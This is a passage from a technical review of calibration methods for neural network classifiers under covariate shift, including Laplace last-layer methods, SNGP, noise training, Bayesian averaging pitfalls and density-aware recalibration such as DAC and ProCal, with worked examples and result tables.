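The uncertainty in the weights therefore shrinks the logit. If m = 4 and v = 10, z is 1.80 and the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.86. Since z has the same sign as m, the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. The formula resembles temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input.

It also keeps confidence from tending to 1 far from the data. In a ReLU network, the features eventually grow in proportion to the input, which is why ordinary confidence tends to 1. Multiplying the features by δ multiplies m by δ and v by δ². For large δ, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible, so z tends to m/√(πv/8). In the example, this limit is 2.02, so the confidence tends to 0.88.

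The limit is below 1 but can be far from 0.5. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that it is at most s(‖μ‖/√(πλ/8)), where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ = 1, this bound is 0.96. With λ = 0.01, the bound is too close to 1 to be useful in practice.

### Choosing the prior variance

To find the covariance C, Kristiadi and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights. For two classes,

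C⁻¹ = I/σ₀² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the training examples, and pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. Each example reduces the variance of the weights in the direction of its feature vector. In a direction orthogonal to every training feature vector, the variance remains σ₀², the prior variance of the weights.

Suppose the sum is 99 in one direction of feature space and 0 in another. A familiar input has a feature of length 1 in the first direction and a logit of 4. An unfamiliar input is identical except for an added feature of length 1 in the second direction.

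| Prior variance | Weight variance, used direction | Weight variance, unused direction | Confidence, familiar input | Confidence, unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 100 | 98% | 65% |

Validation data from the same source as the training data contain only familiar inputs, so they cannot show which prior variance is better. In a real network, however, they do set a rough upper limit on it, because familiar inputs also have small feature components in little-used directions. Kristiadi and colleagues warn that a very large prior variance makes the network underconfident on familiar data.

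They solve this by also using images of random noise. They choose the prior variance that makes the model assign high probabilities to the true classes of validation images and spread its probabilities evenly across classes for the noise images. The chosen value isn't guaranteed to suit inputs less extreme than noise.

The table shows mean confidence for the two ten-class networks used to test the method. "Scaled noise" means random pixels multiplied by 2,000. The last column shows results from treating the weights of every layer as uncertain.

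| Network and images | Plain | Temperature scaling | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, own test images | 97% | 95% | 93% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 63% | 55% | 46% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, scaled noise | 99% | 98% | 17% | 62% |
| MNIST, own test images | 99% | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| MNIST, letters | 82% | 88% | 70% | 59% |
| MNIST, scaled noise | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 56% |

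The theorem covers only two classes, and even for two classes its bound can be close to 1. On scaled noise, the last-layer method worked well for the CIFAR-10 network but failed completely for the MNIST network. Treating all the layers as uncertain avoided this failure, but it increased prediction time on the CIFAR-10 test set from 1.7 seconds to about 150.

The last-layer method also lowers confidence on familiar images. In a two-class test on the most easily confused pair of digits, it lowered the mean confidence on test images from 99.9% to 79.4%. A small network can usually tell two digits apart with more than 79.4% accuracy, so it was probably underconfident. Because softening can only lower confidence, it is also a poor fit for the many current vision networks that are already underconfident on familiar photographs.

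### Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020; extended version 2022) goes further by making the logits return to zero far from the data. Its method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes a network in two places.

The first change is a Gaussian process as the output layer. To avoid the slow exact calculation, SNGP turns the network's feature vector h into D random features,

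φ(h) = √(2V/D) × cos(Wh + b),

where the entries of W and b are random numbers that stay fixed during training. The experiments use D = 1,024. The inner product of two such vectors is approximately the RBF kernel, so an ordinary linear layer on top of them behaves like a Gaussian process. Since a cosine stays between −1 and 1, the logits can't grow without limit.

SNGP then uses the Laplace approximation to compute the covariance of this linear layer's weights in one last pass through the training data. Like the last-layer method, it divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8), but m and √v no longer grow together. As the features move away from those of the training examples, m approaches zero and v approaches its maximum, so each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. The random features only approximate the kernel, and in a one-dimensional test they added small ripples to the predictions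 far from the data.

The second change, spectral normalisation, applies to the hidden layers. A Gaussian process layer's uncertainty depends only on distances between feature vectors, so it stays low for an unfamiliar input if feature collapse has mapped that input close to familiar ones. Collapse affects the output layer in the same way as a length scale that is much too long in the collapsed direction.

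These networks consist of residual blocks, each of which maps its input h to h + g(h). If g changes the distance between any two points to at most α times what it was, with α below 1, then after L blocks the distance between two inputs is between (1 − α)^L and (1 + α)^L times the original. To limit α, SNGP estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If this factor is above a chosen limit c, SNGP scales the matrix down until the factor equals c.

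The guarantee is weak for deep networks. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, a distance can shrink to a thousandth of its original size or grow 58-fold. With α = 0.1 the range is 0.35 to 2.6, but a limit this tight restricts what the network can learn. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network can't preserve all distances when its feature vectors have fewer dimensions than its inputs. They aim to preserve distances approximately, and they tune c on validation data.

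They also argue that predictions should become uniform outside the data. If nothing is known about the outcome there, the safest prediction is the one with the smallest loss in the worst case. For two classes and log loss, predicting 90% for class A gives a loss of 0.11 if A is true and 2.3 if B is true, while predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69 either way. They prove that the uniform prediction also minimizes the worst-case loss for any number of classes and a broad family of loss functions.

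This argument concerns protection against the worst case, and a prediction chosen for that purpose can be miscalibrated. For example, a classifier that is 60% accurate on blurred photographs would be underconfident if it gave each of ten classes a probability of 10%. Liu and colleagues note that a non-uniform prediction can be sensible when an unfamiliar input is related to a known class, as when a classifier trained on trucks is shown a pickup truck.

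### How well SNGP works on shifted data

The 2022 experiments tested SNGP on images with artificial corruptions. The table shows the ECE in percentage points. "GP layer" means a network with the Gaussian process output but no spectral normalisation.

| Corrupted images | Plain network | GP layer | SNGP | Ensemble of ten plain networks | Ensemble of SNGPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.3 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
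| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 14.6 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet | 10.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

A single SNGP was about as well calibrated as an ensemble of ten plain networks on two of the datasets and much better calibrated on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on corrupted images was within a percentage point of the plain network's, so the gain came from more appropriate confidence. SNGP was also faster than an ensemble. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, prediction took 6.3 milliseconds per image with SNGP, 3.9 with a plain network and 38 with an ensemble.

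It is less clear that distance preservation was responsible, because the Gaussian process layer alone did nearly as well on all three datasets. In the 2020 version, however, ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 15.3 points for the plain network, 17.5 for the layer alone and 9.0 for the full method. One change is that the later version fits the kernel's amplitude V on held-out data, and Liu and colleagues point out that V then works much like a temperature.

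Some of the gain may therefore be ordinary recalibration, but the experiments don't show how much because they did not include a plain network with temperature scaling. In the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling alone more than halved the median ECE on shifted CIFAR-10 images, although the networks and corruptions were not identical to those in the SNGP experiments. The SNGP experiments also report only overall errors, so they don't show whether calibration improved most on the images furthest from the training data.

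Spectral normalisation made a clearer difference for text. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognise which of 150 services a user was asking for, then mixed in requests that matched none of them. The ECE was 2.4 points for the plain network, 7.5 with the Gaussian process layer alone, 1.4 for SNGP and 1.3 for an ensemble. The plain network separated matching from non-matching requests with an AUC of 0.90, and SNGP did so with an AUC of 0.97.

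The benefit was smaller on DNA sequences, where the task was to identify ten classes of bacteria and detect sequences from sixty classes discovered later. SNGP raised the AUC for detecting the new classes only from 0.64 to 0.67. The network's features probably contained little of the information needed to tell old classes from new ones, and no output layer can restore that information.

Broader training data can help as much as a change to the model. AugMix, a procedure that trains on random mixtures of distorted images, cut the plain network's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 15.3 points to 3.5. Adding SNGP lowered it to 2.6. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 13.1 points with AugMix alone and 6.4 with both, slightly worse than with SNGP alone. Distorted training images partly fill the region where the corrupted test images lie, so the test images are closer to the training data.

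### Training on noise

One can also teach a network directly to be unsure about strange inputs. Hein and colleagues do this by adding noise images to the training set. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

average cross-entropy on training examples + λ × average log(highest class probability) on noise images.

The second term is smallest when every class has the same probability. In the experiments, λ was 1 and half of each training batch was noise.

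A network could learn to recognise these particular noise images and remain confident about slightly different ones. Before each update, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore searches near each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident. The search is limited to images that differ from the noise image by at most 0.3 in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The update then lowers the network's confidence on the image found.

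The table gives the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence.

| Images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Both methods reduced confidence on noise to 10%, the ideal for ten classes, and ACET also kept it low on the altered noise. Neither method harmed accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network also became less confident on images of house numbers, which neither method had used in training it. But it stayed about as confident as before on CIFAR-100 photographs and images of classrooms.

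A plausible reason is that noise lies far from all natural photographs, so the network can learn to be unsure about noise without becoming less confident in the sparse regions between kinds of photograph. Most realistic shifts would put new inputs in those regions. Similarly, ACET cut the confidence of the network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits from 0.65 to 0.24 on pictures of clothing, but only from 0.82 to 0.75 on handwritten letters, which look more like digits.

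ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem about scaled inputs applies to them. On CIFAR-10, random pixels had to be scaled by a median factor of 45.3 to reach 99.9% confidence, up from 8.1 without ACET. On CIFAR-100, the factor stayed at 9.9. After the scaled pixels were clipped to the permitted range, however, the CIFAR-10 network gave over 95% confidence to only 3.4% of the images, compared with 99.9% without ACET.

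### Kernel densities and density-aware regression

*Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Dey, Xu et al., 2022) instead replaces what a trained model computes in each part of the input space. Random forests and ReLU networks both divide this space into polytopes and extend the pattern in the outermost ones indefinitely.

Kernel density forests and kernel density networks keep only the polytopes that contain training examples, and fit a Gaussian to the examples in each. For a new input, they use the Gaussian of the nearest polytope. For a forest, the distance between two inputs is the share of trees in which they reach different leaves. For a network, it is the share of paths through the layers on which the units' on–off patterns differ.

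The height of the curve, G, multiplies the evidence for each class, and a small constant keeps the evidence from vanishing completely. Suppose that there are two equally common classes, that 90% of the evidence in a polytope favours class A, and that the constant is 0.01. The probability of class A is then

(0.9G + 0.01) / (G + 0.02).

The probability is 89% at the centre of the polytope, where G = 1, 63% where G = 0.01, and 50% where G is almost zero. In general, the prediction approaches the class frequencies in the training set as G approaches zero. Dey and colleagues report good calibration on tabular and image data, both near the training data and far from it, with accuracy mostly unchanged.

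The leaf-based distance isn't enough by itself, because an input far outside the data can reach the same leaves as a training example at the edge, which makes the distance between them zero. The Gaussian curve, which uses ordinary distance, lowers the confidence for such inputs. But a model that returns to the class frequencies is still very confident if one class is much more common, as in the earlier example of mostly healthy scans.

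For regression, Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, make the stated variance inversely proportional to the density of the training data in feature space. They first train a network that predicts a mean and a variance. They then freeze its features, fit a density model to them, and retrain the output layer with the variance

variance(x) = 1 / (2 × density(x) × learned factor(x)).

The density cancels out of the formula for the mean, so it affects only the width of the interval. The method needs one pass through the network. Bui and Liu report that it is competitive with ensembles on tasks such as weather forecasting and estimating depth from images.

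Unlike a Gaussian process's variance, this model's variance has no upper limit and tends to infinity as the density falls to zero. But in the earlier 20-dimensional example, the density was 25 times lower where neighbours were only 17% further away. If the learned factor stayed the same, the standard deviation there would be five times as large, although nothing ensures that the error grows at that rate.

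Bui and Liu also prove that the variance tends to zero as the density tends to infinity, and present this as desirable. That limit is right for model uncertainty but not for noise uncertainty, so the learned factor has to compensate wherever outcomes are noisy.

### When Bayesian averaging makes predictions worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that averaging over the uncertainty in all the weights, rather than making just one layer Bayesian, can seriously reduce accuracy on shifted data. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approximates the exact Bayesian average much more closely than the usual faster methods. A 20-layer network averaged in this way beat an ordinarily trained one by over five percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily pixelated images its accuracy was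 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

The cause is easiest to see in the MNIST digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to it don't affect any training prediction, and the data provide no information about them. In the Bayesian average, these weights keep their prior distribution, so each sampled network has random values for them. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes these weights to zero. If noise then brightens the corner pixels, the ordinary network's predictions don't change, but each sampled network multiplies the noise by its random weights.

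In a model that is linear in its weights, these random effects cancel on average, so the mean prediction stays the same and only the uncertainty grows. ReLU units prevent this cancellation because they set negative sums to zero. Suppose that 100 such pixels rise to 0.5 and that their weights have a prior standard deviation of w. The sum reaching a hidden unit then changes by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5 × √100 × w = 5w. A unit whose sum was zero outputs the positive changes and cuts off the negative ones, so its average output rises to about 2w. Average outputs rise in this way across the whole layer, so later layers receive inputs unlike any in training.

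Izmailov and colleagues proved that the problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, even if no single pixel is. They confirmed this by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise made the Bayesian average much less accurate but hardly affected the ordinary network. Along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two were about equally robust to noise. Convolutional networks have the same weakness if such a sum is constant across all the small patches that their filters process.

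The damage depends on the type of shift. Bayesian averages did relatively well on digits that were rotated, scaled or sheared, since these changes mostly preserve the constant sums, but did badly on noisy digits. With one choice of prior, a Bayesian convolutional network was no better than chance on digits with added brightness or fog, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. The experiments used small networks because the sampling takes so much computation. These main comparisons measure accuracy, not calibration.

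This objection applies much less to the methods that need less compute. Ensembles average several ordinarily trained networks, each with near-zero weights on unused inputs. The last-layer method and SNGP keep a single set of hidden weights and are uncertain only about a linear output layer, so an unused direction in their feature space increases the variance of the logits without shifting their mean. However, these two methods cannot use any useful warning that the hidden layers have discarded.

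As a repair, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer that follows the variation in the training inputs. Along each principal component of the inputs, the prior variance of the weights is

α × (variance of the inputs along that component) + ε,

with a very small ε. Weights on constant inputs then stay close to zero in every sampled network. This made the Bayesian average competitive with ensembles in many tests, especially with noise and with images from a different dataset. It did not solve everything. The average still did worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior brought little improvement until they added another that restricts the sum of each filter's weights. Two simpler ideas, priors that allow occasional large weights and a narrower distribution around the best weights, had not fixed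 the problem.

The repair works by assuming that whatever never varied in training doesn't matter. That is a good assumption for the black corners of an image but can be dangerous elsewhere. If no patient in the training data took a certain drug, a model with this prior would give the drug almost no weight and be nearly as confident about the first patient who takes it as about everyone else.

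## Recalibrating a trained model with local density

Distance-aware models require changes to a network's layers or training. Recalibration takes less work because it leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its confidence scores. The usual methods don't account for how close an input is to the training data, and their corrections often fail under shift. Several newer methods add a measure of local density. This usually helps, but calibration sets contain few distant examples from which to learn how accuracy changes with distance.

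### Ordinary recalibration under shift

In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) used ordinary held-out images to fit five recalibration methods for eleven networks, four trained on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet. They then tested the recalibrated networks on images with increasingly strong changes, such as rotation, blur or snow. Calibration was good on unchanged images. As the changes grew stronger, the networks' confidence fell, but their accuracy fell faster, so they became increasingly overconfident.

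Recalibration sometimes made calibration worse. Averaged over all the changes, ECE was higher with isotonic regression than with no recalibration for seven of the eleven networks, and higher with temperature scaling for two. These two were probably underconfident on clean images, like the EVA network described earlier.

Tomani and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to the pixels of the calibration images at ten strengths, chosen so that the network's accuracy falls in equal steps from its normal level to chance. They then fit the usual recalibration methods to all these images together. The table shows the average ECE, in percentage points, on changed test images that were not in the calibration set.

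| Network | No recalibration | Temperature, clean set | Temperature, noisy set | Isotonic, clean set | Isotonic, noisy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 32.3 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 17.6 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 18.1 | 4.6 |

The noisy set gave a lower error in 51 of the 55 combinations of network and method. It also helped a ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects from unusual angles and against new backgrounds. So random noise can be a useful stand-in for quite different shifts.

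Calibration on clean images gets worse, at least with temperature scaling, whose error there was about as large as with no recalibration. If a classifier is 75% accurate on clean ImageNet images, its average accuracy over the ten noise levels is only about 38%, and a single temperature can't calibrate it well on both the cleanest and the noisiest images. Isotonic regression largely avoided this problem, probably because it can lower moderate confidence a lot and high confidence only a little.

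But that works only if the network is already less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. If it gives a familiar and an unfamiliar image the same probabilities, recalibration needs information beyond the network's outputs to treat them differently.

### A temperature that depends on distance

Density-aware calibration (DAC), which Tomani and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each input x its own temperature:

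S(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L.

Here s₁ to s_L are distances from x to its k-th nearest training example, each measured at a different layer of the network. The weights w₁ to w_L set how much each distance matters. DAC learns these weights and w₀ from the calibration set by minimising the squared error of the class probabilities. If all the weights except w₀ are zero, the method reduces to temperature scaling.

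Suppose there is one layer and S(x) = 0.4 + 3s. The temperature is 1 for a familiar image with s = 0.2 and 2.5 for a more isolated one with s = 0.7. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 4, the confidence is 0.98 for the first image and 0.83 for the second. The predicted class stays the same, as with temperature scaling.

DAC keeps the weights on the distances positive. Otherwise, a chance pattern in the calibration set could produce a negative weight, and the most isolated inputs would then get the highest confidence.

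The rescaled logits can go into any other recalibration method. Ensemble temperature scaling, for example, worked well with DAC. It mixes the original probabilities, temperature-scaled ones and equal probabilities for all classes. The table shows the ECE in percentage points, averaged over clean images and 18 types of corruption at five strengths.

| Network | No recalibration | Ensemble temperature scaling | The same with DAC |
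|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 23.83 | 8.76 | 8.40 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 13.28 | 6.34 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.49 | 8.40 | 7.99 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.71 | 6.56 | 3.98 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.78 | 3.72 | 3.34 |

In their main comparison of twelve networks and five recalibration methods, DAC lowered this average in 59 of the 60 combinations. The error rose only for DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 with a small neural network as the second recalibration step, from 11.02 to 15.01. Tomani and colleagues did not tune that method's settings, which may have contributed to the increase. The gain was small for ViT-B, a transformer that was already fairly well calibrated under corruption.

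Distances between logit vectors alone helped somewhat, but adding distances from hidden layers helped much more. When DAC was fitted using layers from throughout the network, its weights were concentrated on a few layers, never including the logit layer. This is consistent with the feature collapse described earlier. Using every layer was not reliably better than using a selection, probably because more weights had to be estimated from the calibration set.

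For DenseNet169, the ECE fell by 39%, but the Brier score, which is the squared error of the class probabilities, fell only from 0.651 to 0.644. These results are compatible because much of the Brier score comes from uncertainty that no recalibration can remove. The averages could also improve just because DAC lowers confidence more for heavy corruption than for light corruption. They don't show whether DAC correctly separates images in sparse regions from images in dense ones at the same corruption strength.

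DAC also did little to identify objects from classes the network had never seen. On ObjectNet, the AUC for using confidence to separate these images from familiar ones rose only from 0.847 to 0.855.

### Confidence and proximity together

ProCal, the method of Xiong and colleagues, estimates how often the classifier is right at each combination of confidence and proximity, the same two quantities their PIECE measure uses. This requires far fewer labels than estimating accuracy throughout a feature space with hundreds of dimensions.

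One version is for confidences that vary continuously, such as those from temperature scaling. It divides the calibration examples into those that the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and estimates the density of confidence and proximity in each group with a kernel. If r is the overall accuracy, the new confidence at confidence P and proximity D is

r × density(P, D among right) / [r × density(P, D among right) + (1 − r) × density(P, D among wrong)].

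Suppose 80% of the predictions are right and two images, one isolated and one crowded, have a confidence of 0.9. For the isolated image, the density at its confidence and proximity is 1 among right predictions and 2 among wrong ones, so its new confidence is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. For the crowded image, the densities are 4 and 1, so its new confidence is 3.2/(3.2 + 0.2) = 0.94.

The other version suits methods such as isotonic regression, which give many examples exactly the same confidence. It sorts the calibration examples into bins by confidence and proximity and shifts each confidence by part of its bin's error:

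new confidence = P + λ × (accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin).

Xiong and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so in a bin with 60% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.8, a prediction with confidence 0.82 moves to 0.72. They prove that the full correction, with λ = 1, can't raise the Brier score of a two-class classifier if the calibration set is large enough. The proof applies to new cases from the same source as the calibration set, so it gives no guarantee under covariate shift.

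A λ below 1 limits the harm from noisy estimates in bins with few labels. If a bin's true error is g and its estimate has standard error σ, the best λ is g²/(g² + σ²). At 70% accuracy and a true error of 10 points, the best λ is 0.5 with 21 labels in the bin and 0.91 with 210. If the true error is 1 point, the best λ with 210 labels is 0.09, and using 0.5 instead would increase the typical error from 1 point to about 1.7.

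This may explain why ProCal sometimes did not help. MultiNLI is a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and its "mismatched" part contains kinds of text the model was not trained on. After isotonic regression, the ECE on this part was already only 0.88 points. Adding the bin shift raised it to 1.43, and PIECE rose from 2.46 to 2.61. On the matched part, the ECE fell slightly, from 1.30 to 1.23. Histogram binning, a cruder method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, also got worse with ProCal on some ImageNet networks.

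Calibration improved most where it was poor to begin with. On iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs with some common classes and many rare ones, ProCal cut a ResNet-50's ECE from 4.85 points to 0.78. The table shows how much of this reduction came from proximity.

| Method on iNaturalist | ECE | PIECE |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 4.85 | 4.91 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.03 | 2.34 |
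| Multi-class isotonic regression | 1.05 | 1.63 |
| ProCal | 0.78 | 1.51 |
| Temperature scaling, then ProCal | 0.70 | 1.43 |

Before recalibration, the ECE and PIECE were almost equal, so errors on isolated and crowded images hardly cancelled out. Multi-class isotonic regression achieved most of the improvement without using proximity. The remaining PIECE values may be mostly noise, since each of the 150 cells contained about 333 test images. The headline improvement is therefore real, but it provides little evidence about the effect of density.

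Xiong and colleagues' results on the ImageNet-Sketch drawings are better evidence. Temperature scaling raised the vision transformer's ECE from 3.91 points to 7.60, and adding ProCal lowered it to 2.38. Isotonic regression left an ECE of 0.28 and a PIECE of 4.24, as reported earlier, and adding the bin shift raised the ECE to 1.22 but lowered PIECE to 2.73. Someone who looked only at the ECE would have rejected the bin shift, even though it made the confidence more accurate for both isolated and crowded drawings.

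### Using the labels of nearby examples

DAC and ProCal use only an input's distances to nearby examples, so two equally isolated inputs with the same logits get the same confidence, even if the model is much more accurate around one of them. Two methods from 2026 use the labels of nearby examples instead.

Wang, Yu and Ming (2026), in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, start with the output of an ordinary recalibration method, which they call the anchor. They then find the m calibration examples nearest to the input in feature space and mix in the class frequencies among them:

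new probability of class k = (1 − α) × anchor + α × (neighbours of class k + 1/K) / (m + 1).

K is the number of classes, and the 1/K term keeps a class without neighbours from getting a frequency of zero. Suppose there are two classes, the anchor gives class A 90%, and 11 of the 19 nearest examples belong to A. The local frequency is 11.5/20 = 57.5%. With α = 0.4, the new probability is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 57.5% = 77%.

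The method chooses m and α separately for each input. It tries different values, predicts each neighbour's label from the anchor and the other neighbours, and keeps the values with the lowest log loss. Wang and colleagues divide the calibration set into parts and compute the anchor for each part from the other parts, so that the anchor is not fitted to labels it later helps predict.

A simulation with known true probabilities shows why they mix the network's softmax output with the frequency among neighbours rather than use the neighbours alone. Near the boundary between two classes, the frequency among 50 neighbours gave the better probabilities, with an average error of 0.097 against 0.107 for the softmax output. But over all inputs the softmax output was better, with an average error of 0.094 against 0.106.

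The refinement often lowered both the log loss and the ECE of four recalibration methods on tabular data about obesity, two sets of medical images and CIFAR-100, though not in every combination. An extension combines several sets of features that describe the same case. In distinguishing melanomas from moles, its ECE was 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 for a simpler method that calibrates a model for each set and averages their predictions. Part of that gain probably came from considering the features jointly, because accuracy also rose by about a percentage point.

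Wang and colleagues prove that the recalibrated probabilities approach the true ones as the calibration set grows. The proof assumes that the density of the feature vectors never falls below some positive level, which rules out nearly empty regions. They acknowledge that local frequencies have weak support in sparse regions and should count for less there.

For an input outside the data, the refinement could even worsen overconfidence. It always uses m neighbours, however far away, and adapts its weights to their distances. If 50 neighbours at the edge of the data all belong to one of ten classes, that class's local frequency is 50.1/51, or 98%. An input far beyond the edge would get the same frequency as one just inside it. If the anchor gave that class a probability of 80%, an α of 0.5 would raise it to 89%.

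LoCal Nets, the method of Barbera and colleagues, use neighbours only during training. A second network takes the trained classifier's features and learns a shorter feature vector and new logits. Its loss has two terms. The first is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the network's class probabilities and the kernel-weighted class frequencies around the same example, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The second is the cross-entropy between the local frequencies and the true labels. Minimising it moves nearby examples of the same class closer together.

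The table compares LoCal Nets with temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible adjustment of all the class probabilities.

| Data | Measure | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration | LoCal Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 88.4% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Log loss | 0.362 | 0.332 | 0.347 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 67.0% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Log loss | 1.277 | 1.154 | 1.125 |
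| Tissue images | Accuracy | 60.3% | 61.7% | 63.0% |
| Tissue images | Log loss | 1.112 | 1.052 | 1.012 |

LoCal Nets also had the lowest average local calibration error on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.0079, about 36% lower than the original classifier's, while the next best method had 0.0086. Their ordinary ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.48 points, slightly worse than Dirichlet calibration's 0.37. The largest local errors improved less consistently. On CIFAR-100 the largest was 0.702, almost the same as with Platt scaling, a much older method that fits a logistic curve.

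These tests used images from the same sources as the training data, so they are evidence of better local calibration but not of better calibration under shift. At prediction time, a LoCal Net is an ordinary network and measures no distances. Its loss does not control how its logits extrapolate outside the data.

### Beyond the calibration set

All these methods learn from labeled calibration examples and then apply the result to inputs that may lie much farther from the training data. They differ in how they extrapolate to those inputs.

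| Method | Correction for an input far beyond the calibration examples |
|---|---|
| Perturbed calibration set | The same as for a familiar input with the same probabilities |
| DAC | The temperature keeps rising in a straight line, up to a ceiling |
| ProCal | Roughly the same as for the most isolated calibration examples |
| Refinement with neighbours' labels | Based on class frequencies at the edge of the data |
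| LoCal Nets | Whatever the second network's logits imply |

The temperature in DAC has an upper limit because DAC scales all feature vectors to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. In the example with S(x) = 0.4 + 3s, the temperature can't exceed 6.4. The logits have no upper limit, so DAC doesn't prevent the near certainty that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. If the top logit leads by 40, the confidence is still 99.8% at the highest temperature.

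ProCal's correction levels off far from the training data because its proximity score decays exponentially with distance. A mean distance of 5 gives a proximity of 0.007 and a mean distance of 50 gives practically zero, so the method can hardly distinguish them. This is reasonable if accuracy also levels off, but it leaves the model overconfident if accuracy keeps falling.

How well a learned relationship between distance and error holds after a shift depends largely on why the new inputs are far from the training data. An image in an ordinary calibration set may be isolated because it shows a rare breed of dog or an odd pose, while an image after the shift may be equally isolated because of fog. The model's accuracy on these two kinds of image can be very different at the same distance.

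DAC learned only from clean images and still improved calibration on corrupted ones, which suggests that the link often carries over. But artificial corruption is a favourable test, because stronger corruption usually both moves the features further and destroys more information. The features of the satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested changed relatively little under corruption, so the temperature might rise too little for those models.

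The link can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose DAC has learned the line above and is applied to inputs at s = 0.9, where the temperature is 3.1. A logit lead of 4 gives a confidence of 78%. If the inputs are like the frozen puddles at −40 °C and the classifier is still right 98% of the time, it is underconfident by 20 points. If it is right only half the time, it is overconfident by 28 points. Clean calibration data that end at s = 0.5 fit both cases equally well.

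More calibration data of the same kind don't solve this. Tomani and colleagues found that larger calibration sets improved DAC on clean images but made it worse on heavily corrupted ones. They attribute this to overfitting, though more data usually reduce overfitting in the ordinary sense. Instead, calibrating on a large clean set may fit the weights very closely to clean images, and those weights may not be the best ones for images further from the clean data.

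### The cost of finding neighbours

A simple search compares each new input with every stored example. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with feature vectors of 2,048 numbers, each search takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, and the stored vectors take up about 10 gigabytes. DAC needs a separate search at every layer it uses.

Searching a sample of the stored examples is usually enough. For ImageNet, DAC searches only 1% of the training images. On a graphics processor, a DenseNet169 with DAC took 37.1 milliseconds per image, compared with 34.1 for ensemble temperature scaling alone. Fitting DAC took about 14 minutes. ProCal searches 25,000 held-out images at a single layer, which took 0.04 milliseconds per image. With a vision transformer, the total time rose from 5.60 milliseconds to 5.70 for the bin shift and 6.29 for the version with densities.

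For a large network, the extra time is therefore minor. Memory can be a bigger problem on small devices, as Xiong and colleagues point out, although their stored feature vectors took only 229 megabytes. After training, LoCal Nets avoid both the extra time and the extra memory.

### How few labels limit the correction

The harder limit is the number of labels in sparse regions. Suppose a calibration set has 5,000 examples, of which 100 are isolated, with s around 0.5. If the classifier is right on 90 of these 100, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such examples is about 84% to 96%.

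If every prediction has a logit lead of 4, each accuracy corresponds to one correct temperature. The table assumes a temperature of 1 at s = 0.2, where labels are plentiful, and extends a straight line through both points to s = 0.8.

| True accuracy at s = 0.5 | Correct temperature at s = 0.5 | Extended temperature at s = 0.8 | Confidence at s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 2.41 | 3.82 | 74% |
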